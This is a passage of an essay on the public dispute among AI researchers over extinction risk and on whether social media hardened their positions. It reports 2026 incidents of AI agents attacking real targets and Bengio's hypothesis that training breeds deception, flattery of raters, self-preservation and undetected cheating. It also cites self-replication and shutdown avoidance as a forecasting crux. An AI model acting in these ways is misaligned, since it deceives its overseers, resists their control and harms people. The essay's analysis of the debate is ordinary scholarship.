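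In the same interview he called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He also said that effective altruism, a movement that has worked extensively on AI risk, was "super toxic" and that its followers in the laboratories suffered from paranoia. These comments were harsher than his remark in the autumn of 2023 that some AI leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. His tone changed gradually, however. The Decoder quoted him calling Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems" while he still worked for Meta.

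"Deluded" is also hard to reconcile with the accusation LeCun made seven weeks later. The word implies that a man believes his own warnings, which hyping a danger to stay in control does not require. LeCun may have meant both, since people can sincerely exaggerate a threat and also enjoy being the ones who guard against it. But he had distinguished the two more clearly in 2023, when he vouched for Hassabis's sincerity.

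The best evidence in his record that his position had hardened is his explanation of the attacks. In 2019 and 2023 he trusted developers not to run a dangerous machine without safeguards, but in 2026 he blamed the attacks on the laboratories' poor grasp of security. If he is right about the laboratories, his earlier confidence in their good sense looks misplaced. In the interview as reported, he concluded only that better engineering would have prevented the attacks.

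That is not proof. He had always expected engineers to make mistakes and fix them, as they did with turbojets, and these agents were not the very powerful machines he had in mind in 2019. He had also never said how many careless laboratories it would take to change his mind.

### Hinton and Bengio in the autumn of 2026

The worried researchers saw the same incidents as confirmation. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio called them a real-world preview of losing control of AI. Two days later, in the blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he began his explanation with how developers train the models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals and trying to survive. Trial and error then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including flattery and deception that win the approval of human raters.

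Bengio thinks this training could produce something like self-preservation, partly through instrumental convergence and partly through imitation of people who want to survive. He also thinks the laboratories' fixes may make things worse. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (董静, 2026) reports his warning that developers may be rewarding and selecting systems that cheat without getting caught.

Bengio called his explanations hypotheses and said the outcome was not inevitable. His explanations lead to a different prediction from LeCun's. If leaky sandboxes were the whole problem, better ones should end the attacks even as models improve. If Bengio is right, the misbehaviour will get more serious as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. Either man could therefore be visibly proved wrong, and his response would be a much better test of whether he is entrenched than anything he has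 posted so far.

Bengio was less careful in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, where he said that agents had acted dangerously "against instructions". That describes some of the incidents, but not the ones in which testers had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. People who were already worried could read too much into the evidence, just as LeCun could make too little of it.

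Hinton told Ma that an AI might derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people", even without a bad actor. The worried side had been making the same argument about subgoals since 2019. Hinton's opinion of the companies was further from LeCun's than ever. On 20 November 2026, two days before LeCun's post about Amodei, Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton was pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology.

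### Ng, Tegmark and Yudkowsky

Ng changed his emphasis more than his conclusion. Between 2023 and 2024 he moved from accusing large companies of spreading fear to arguing about the effects of policies. His 2026 letter on "anti-AI propaganda" shows that he still disagreed with his opponents.

Tegmark's institute changed its demand. Its 2025 statement, issued two years after the pause letter, called for a ban on superintelligence alone until the public supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. The ban would cover fewer systems than the pause, but for much longer. Bengio signed the statement, as did Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter.

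Yudkowsky was pessimistic before any of these exchanges. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem of making AI safe "or even try very hard". In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a reporter recalled that Yudkowsky told him when they first met that there was a 99.5 per cent chance of AI killing him.

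Yudkowsky became a little more hopeful about what people could do. *The Problem* says that governments can avert a catastrophe if they act aggressively enough. A year after his book with Nate Soares came out, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave away copies because they needed "all hands on deck", which suggests they had not resigned themselves to a dignified death. Soares still thought humanity more likely than not had less than 10 years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

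It is harder to say what would lower Yudkowsky's estimate. A *Guardian* review of the book, reposted as *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), notes his failed prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but fairly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Under Yudkowsky's theory of AI, everything may look manageable until a system becomes powerful enough to win, so safe years before that point would hardly count against the theory. His certainty may come from the theory's structure rather than from having defended it on X.

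### Points on which they moved closer

The two sides moved apart on some questions but closer on how to design safe AI. In 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, which brought his position close to LeCun's proposal for objective-driven AI. They still disagreed about whether AI should be submissive to humans, but in 2023 they had hardly discussed designs with each other.

Bengio shared more of LeCun's worry about corporate control of AI than their posts suggested. In a November 2023 interview with Business Insider, he called the concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk. Both men feared that a few companies would control AI. They disagreed about whether open release was a safe way to prevent that, a narrower dispute than the one about whether extinction risk was real.

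### Whether public argument was the cause

Some participants changed their positions even while defending themselves in public. Hinton shortened his timeline, Bengio came to see existing systems as dangerous, and Tegmark's institute rewrote its demand. It is much harder to show that public argument kept a particular person from changing his position, because nobody can observe what LeCun, for example, would have thought if he had never joined Twitter. Experiments on social media can measure how arguing affects users on average, but not how it affected him.

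The participants who had argued about extinction in public the longest changed their positions the least. LeCun had been dismissing robot takeovers on Facebook since at least 2016, and Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for two decades. Hinton and Bengio, who changed more, had said much less about it before 2023. Years of public argument may have entrenched people's views, or people with firm views may be more likely to argue for years. Yudkowsky's early career is also a counterexample to entrenchment, because as a young man he publicly urged people to build superintelligence as fast as possible, then reversed his position in the early 2000s.

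Any of several other factors could make a participant seem more extreme in 2026 than in 2023, even if the arguments on X did not change what he believed. LeCun left Meta and founded a company whose success depends on LLMs being a dead end. The models improved, and some of them attacked real targets. Journalists also chose which remarks to print, and Fortune's headline made a position sound more sweeping than the interview did.

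LeCun already held his opinion in 2016, so the arguments of 2023 cannot have created it. At most, they made him slower to revise it when the evidence changed. His reaction to the 2026 incidents is consistent with that, but someone who started out very confident and thought the evidence was weak would probably have reacted the same way.

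## Did short posts make the disagreement harder to resolve?

Social media is an obvious suspect, but people who blame it may have quite different things in mind. Four features of X and Facebook might have stopped the researchers from settling anything, and each would leave different evidence behind:

- Posts leave too little room for an argument. If so, people should agree more when they can write or talk at length.
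- The audience rewards attacks. People should then become ruder as they collect likes, and behave better when nobody is watching.
- Public commitment makes it costly to back down. People who have said little in public should then change their minds more readily than people who have said a lot.
- Feeds spread hostile posts. Readers should then come to dislike the other side more, even if nobody's arguments change.

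The character limit is a weak explanation for how the best-known exchanges went, because paying subscribers could already write long posts when LeCun and Yudkowsky argued in April 2023. Habit and readers' impatience may have kept many posts short instead.

### Experiments on social media

In November 2017, Twitter doubled the limit on a post from 140 to 280 characters. For *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter* (2019), Kokil Jaidka, Alvin Zhou and Yphtach Lelkes analysed 358,242 replies to American politicians from the months before and after. Replies became less uncivil, more polite and more constructive, but also less empathetic and respectful. Other changes that November could have contributed. The study also measured how people wrote, not what they believed, so longer posts may have been more pleasant to read without persuading anyone.

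There is better evidence that audiences reward attacks. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word referring to the opposing side raised the odds that someone would share the post by 67 per cent. William Brady and colleagues (2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that people expressed more outrage after an angry post had attracted more likes and shares than usual. The effect was small. Someone who got twice the usual response would express 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. That could add up over years of daily posting and might explain why LeCun's remarks about Amodei gradually became sharper, though he may simply have grown exasperated.

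In Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's classic 1955 experiment on commitment, students judged the lengths of lines after hearing several other people give wrong answers. Those who had first written down and signed their own judgement gave in to the group much less often than those who had written nothing. Commitment therefore helped students keep to the correct answer. LeCun's public record could make him more resistant to arguments about extinction, whether they are good or bad.

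Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) tested how seeing more posts from political opponents affects people's views. They surveyed about 1,650 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly, and paid a random selection to follow an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians and commentators on the other side. After a month, Republicans had become more conservative, by between 0.11 and 0.59 standard deviations depending on how closely they paid attention. Democrats had become slightly more liberal, though this could have been due to chance. Ro'ee Levy (2021) got a more encouraging result on Facebook, where people who agreed to follow news outlets from the other side came to dislike that side a little less, though their political opinions did not change.

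Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the effect of the feed itself. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people on X installed a browser extension that used an LLM to spot posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days, the extension moved such posts down some people's feeds and up other people's. Moving the posts down made people feel warmer toward the other party, and moving them up made people feel colder, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

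A larger study suggests that cruder methods do not easily produce this effect. In the autumn of 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. The Facebook users saw less uncivil material as a result, but after three months the researchers could not detect any change in polarisation on either platform.

### Whether the results apply to scientists

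Most of these experiments are about American party politics. Democrats and Republicans belonged to rival groups before they went online, whereas Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had been allies for decades. Voters can also judge a policy by which party proposed it. AI researchers had no such shortcut at first, although by late 2023 some of them were labeling each other "doomers" or defenders of Big Tech.

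The people in the experiments were also mostly reading posts, whereas the main participants in the extinction dispute were writing them. A feed that makes readers 2 points colder towards the other side might explain the tone of the replies under LeCun's posts, but it is a much weaker explanation for why LeCun disagreed with Hinton, whose views he had known at first hand for years.

*Clark ASN Adversarial Collaboration* (2022), slides from a talk by the psychologist Cory Clark, lists studies in which scientists' existing beliefs affected how they judged their own and their colleagues' research. In one of them, from 1977, Michael Mahoney sent journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results. The reviewers rated the method more harshly when the results contradicted their own theory. Their reviews were confidential and could be any length, so similar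 bias in researchers' posts on X is weak evidence that the platform caused it.

A better test is to see what happened when people argued about the same question in other formats. Each of the formats below removes some of the suspected causes:

| Format | Room to argue | Large audience | Pressure to defend a public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | Little in most posts | Yes | Strong |
| Munk Debate | An evening | Yes, with a vote | Strong |
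| Hinton and Ng's conversation | A recorded discussion | Yes, afterwards | Strong |
| Adversarial collaboration | Eight weeks | No | Weaker |

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then the closing statements.

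Before the debate in Toronto, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 per cent against, and 92 per cent said the debate might change their minds. The final vote was 64 to 36. The side that gains votes usually wins such debates, so LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, had won.

That result means very little. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers had to collect the second vote by email, and von Wendt did not know how many people had answered. If LeCun and Mitchell's supporters were slightly keener to reply, the total would have moved even if nobody had changed sides. Suppose 40 per cent of the motion's supporters answered the email and 46 per cent of its opponents did:

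supporters: 0.67 × 0.40 = 26.8 per cent of the audience

opponents: 0.33 × 0.46 ≈ 15.2 per cent of the audience

supporters' share of the replies: 26.8 ÷ (26.8 + 15.2) ≈ 64 per cent

The organisers created another confusion by announcing that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinion (Munk Debates, 2023), because the vote measured only the net change. If 13 people in every 100 had switched to LeCun's side and 10 had switched to Bengio's, the result would also have moved by 3 points, although 23 per cent of the audience would have changed their minds. To measure how many people switched, the organisers would have had to match each person's two votes.

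Ticket holders are also an unusual group. Kestin and Soares report that before anyone spoke at the Harvard event in 2026, the audience put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average. That was about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. People who spend an evening on this subject may have already thought about it, so a speaker may change their views less.

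The debate provided details that posts on X usually lacked, including estimates of the risk. Tegmark put it above 10 per cent, while LeCun said it was about as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Those figures differ by a factor of at least ten million. The debate also showed that LeCun and Mitchell, who were on the same side, disagreed about a lot. LeCun expected machines to surpass people eventually, while Mitchell thought such machines were too far off to worry about.

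But the extra time did not keep the speakers on the subject. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, listed five ways in which the two sides had talked past each other. Byrnes works on AI safety and agreed with Bengio and Tegmark that the risk was real, but he criticised all four speakers:

- They disagreed about whether a danger still counts if people will probably deal with it. Fires rarely destroy whole cities, because fire departments and building rules stop them. An observer might conclude that the danger is small, but a fire chief has to treat it as serious. LeCun talked like the observer, and Bengio and Tegmark like the fire chief.
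- They drifted into arguing about when powerful AI would arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it. The motion set no date and did not mention LLMs. Byrnes pointed out that everyone would call a giant meteor due in 2123 an existential threat.
- They used arguments partly to convey which side was sensible and which was not.
- They moved from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Byrnes thought the risk was very large and still mildly opposed a proposed ban on big training runs.
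- They argued about whether extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Mitchell pressed this point, but it matters only if the risk is small, which was what she needed to show.

The same confusions appeared in the exchanges on X, where LeCun answered Tegmark's question about extinction by defending open research. Four distinguished scientists made the same mistakes in an evening-long debate with a professional moderator, so the shortness of posts cannot be the only cause. A moderator who kept returning to the motion might have helped more than another hour of discussion.

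Byrnes thought the real disagreement with LeCun was technical. LeCun believed he knew in outline how to build human-level AI that would obey people, and Byrnes believed the same design would produce machines that pursued their own interests. Byrnes expected that if LeCun changed his mind about this, he would also give up many of his other arguments. For example, LeCun's claim that good AI would stop bad AI depends on someone knowing how to build powerful AI that is good.

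The written discussion afterwards led to at least one correction, which there had been no time for in the live debate. Von Wendt had published a table giving Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio explained in one short comment that the figure referred to the chance of superhuman AI, and that he had obtained it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt, who wanted to get the facts right, thanked him and changed the table.

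### Hinton and Ng in conversation

Ng tried a friendlier format the same month. He posted a recorded conversation with Hinton on X and listed two points of agreement. Both men thought that LLMs understand the world, and that AI scientists needed a rough consensus about risk, like the one climate scientists had reached about warming, so that governments could make good policy. Ng hoped that settling technical questions one by one would move the field towards that consensus.

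Nobody was trying to win the conversation, which gave it an advantage over the Munk Debate. Both men had already taken public positions, yet they found common ground on a question that divided Hinton from LeCun. But Ng published what they had agreed on, so the recording is a poor guide to how much they still disputed.

Ng and Hinton agreed about understanding but drew opposite conclusions about the danger. By the end of October they were arguing on X over whether large technology companies were behind fears of extinction. One conversation was unlikely to settle the matter, but their continued disagreement casts doubt on Ng's method. Agreeing on a list of technical questions brings people closer only if the list includes the questions their conclusions depend on.

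### Eight weeks of structured argument

The most thorough attempt to find those questions was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It took place in April and May 2023, while LeCun and Yudkowsky were arguing on X. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, according to its report *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Everyone in the worried group was a specialist, as were two of the sceptics. The other nine sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

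The project followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters had ended with very different forecasts of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's format. Participants made forecasts alone, then revised them after talking to fellow experts or fellow superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate and a final revision.

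In 2023 the participants had eight weeks to read, forecast, write to each other and talk on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 changed as follows:

sceptics: 0.10% → 0.12%

worried group: 25% → 20%

gap: 24.9 points → 19.9 points

The gap between the groups closed by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its forecasts. The discussion may have had an even smaller effect than this suggests. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project, and no comparison group made forecasts twice without discussion in between. The organisers had recruited people who disagreed strongly, and people chosen for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again. With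 11 people in each group, one or two could have moved the median.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, both during the project and in later surveys, so the sceptics had not simply failed to understand the arguments. They had also studied the subject for the equivalent of two working weeks and still put the risk at about one in a thousand, which weakens Field's suggestion that scepticism comes partly from unfamiliarity.

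These results are the best evidence against blaming short posts, because the participants had time, expert opponents and no audience, and still ended almost as far apart as they began. X may still have done harm, since people who can explain each other's views are better off than people who trade insults, even if they never agree. The results also don't rule out that personal stakes kept some people from changing their minds. Some of the worried specialists may have had careers or friendships that depended on the danger being real, and one reader of the results thought they had more to lose from changing their minds than the superforecasters did.

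The collaboration mainly produced a set of cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their estimates. Without such a finding, the worried group would be somewhat reassured. LeCun and Hinton never set each other a test like this.

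Even so, the organisers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. They also found that people's favourite topics, such as the economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities, were poor cruxes. Much of the argument between Hinton and LeCun had been about those abilities.

The two groups agreed on more than you would guess from their headline estimates. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90 per cent that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 per cent. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. They differed greatly about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main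 force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The dispute reflected different ways of thinking about the future. The sceptics reasoned from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. More discussion is unlikely to settle which precedent fits, since neither is much like the invention of AI.

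One of the most informative cruxes was whether peers changed their minds. Members of both groups said this would heavily affect their own estimates. That is sensible if the peers have seen good evidence, but it also means a group can keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

### Beliefs and values

Evidence will not bring people together if they want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether this was why people disagreed about AI. They used LLMs to analyze what guests had said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. The LLMs broke each opinion into its premises and sorted these into claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

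On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and judged that 82 per cent of the pairs reached contradictory conclusions. They then looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers resolved everything else. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
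|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers mostly agreed about the present and about what would be bad, but disagreed about what AI would become and what would follow. Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, with each person's AI assistant blocking manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but would get no second chance after losing control of a superintelligence.

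The method has weaknesses. Guests were talking to a host, not to each other, so a pair might have cleared up some contradictions in conversation. The method also relied on LLMs to distinguish values from forecasts. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither objected to 196 of them, but their check did not cover the later step of finding disagreements. The method could also miss a difference in values between people who share a goal. LeCun and Bengio both want people to survive, yet Bengio suspected in 2019 that they differed over how much risk was tolerable.

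The eight-week collaboration had a similar result, though, and its participants had every chance to bring up their values. Both studies suggest that the dispute is hard to resolve because much of the evidence does not exist yet, and a longer post cannot supply it.

Koçak and colleagues also found that in 76 per cent of cases, the argument for a guest's conclusion depended on at least one premise the guest had not stated. All ordinary speech leaves things out, and the models had to infer what was missing. But these interviews often run for hours, so people do not necessarily spell out their assumptions even when they have room to.

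### The pause letter and Coxon's resignation

Posts may affect the public more than they affect opponents. In *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) looked for such an effect after the pause letter. They collected tweets about ChatGPT and LLMs from 15 March to 12 April 2023 and built a network of 1,323 accounts from replies, reposts and mentions.

On 28 March, as the letter reached the news, the number of tweets containing "risk", "danger" or "harm" rose sharply, largely because people reposted a few influential accounts. It returned to its usual level the next day. The average tone barely changed throughout the month, staying between 0.02 and 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

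The study measured vocabulary and mood, and a person can become convinced of a danger without posting negative tweets about ChatGPT. The researchers also left out quote posts, which people often use to mock opponents, because their tone is hard to score. Still, the study gives no sign that one of the most famous documents in the dispute changed this conversation for more than a day.

Three years later, a few posts had a much larger effect. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely thought their work might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Two days later, the post with that second claim had 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Constantin (2026), in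 *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 million views for the opening post.

Other insiders backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10 per cent in a reply that got 40.2 million views. His Anthropic colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Coxon had left two months before he would have received his shares, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company.

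The posts were neither longer nor better argued than those of 2023, so their form does not explain their reach. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's results in mathematics had made people more receptive to such warnings. Newspapers and television also helped the posts spread. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and he was on CNN the next evening.

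The thread did not persuade its opponents. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Lambert, who builds and studies open models, believed that Coxon was sincere and that many people at the laboratories agreed with him. He took AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously, but considered the chance of complete extinction "so low it isn’t worth discussing". Three weeks later, LeCun told Forlini that such warnings from the heads of AI companies were "incredibly destructive for everybody" and terrible marketing for the industry.

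A short post is a good way to report what one's colleagues believe, and Coxon's was strong evidence that his were not pretending to be worried. But LeCun had accepted in 2023 that some AI leaders were genuinely worried, and Lambert did not doubt it either, which helps explain their reaction. To change their minds, Coxon would have needed evidence that his colleagues were right.

Polls suggest that the public had become more anxious, but none separates the effect of the thread from the effect of the summer's attacks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

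According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among American liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts can become conflicts of identity. If that happens here, the experiments on Democrats and Republicans will apply to the extinction dispute much better than they did to LeCun and Hinton.
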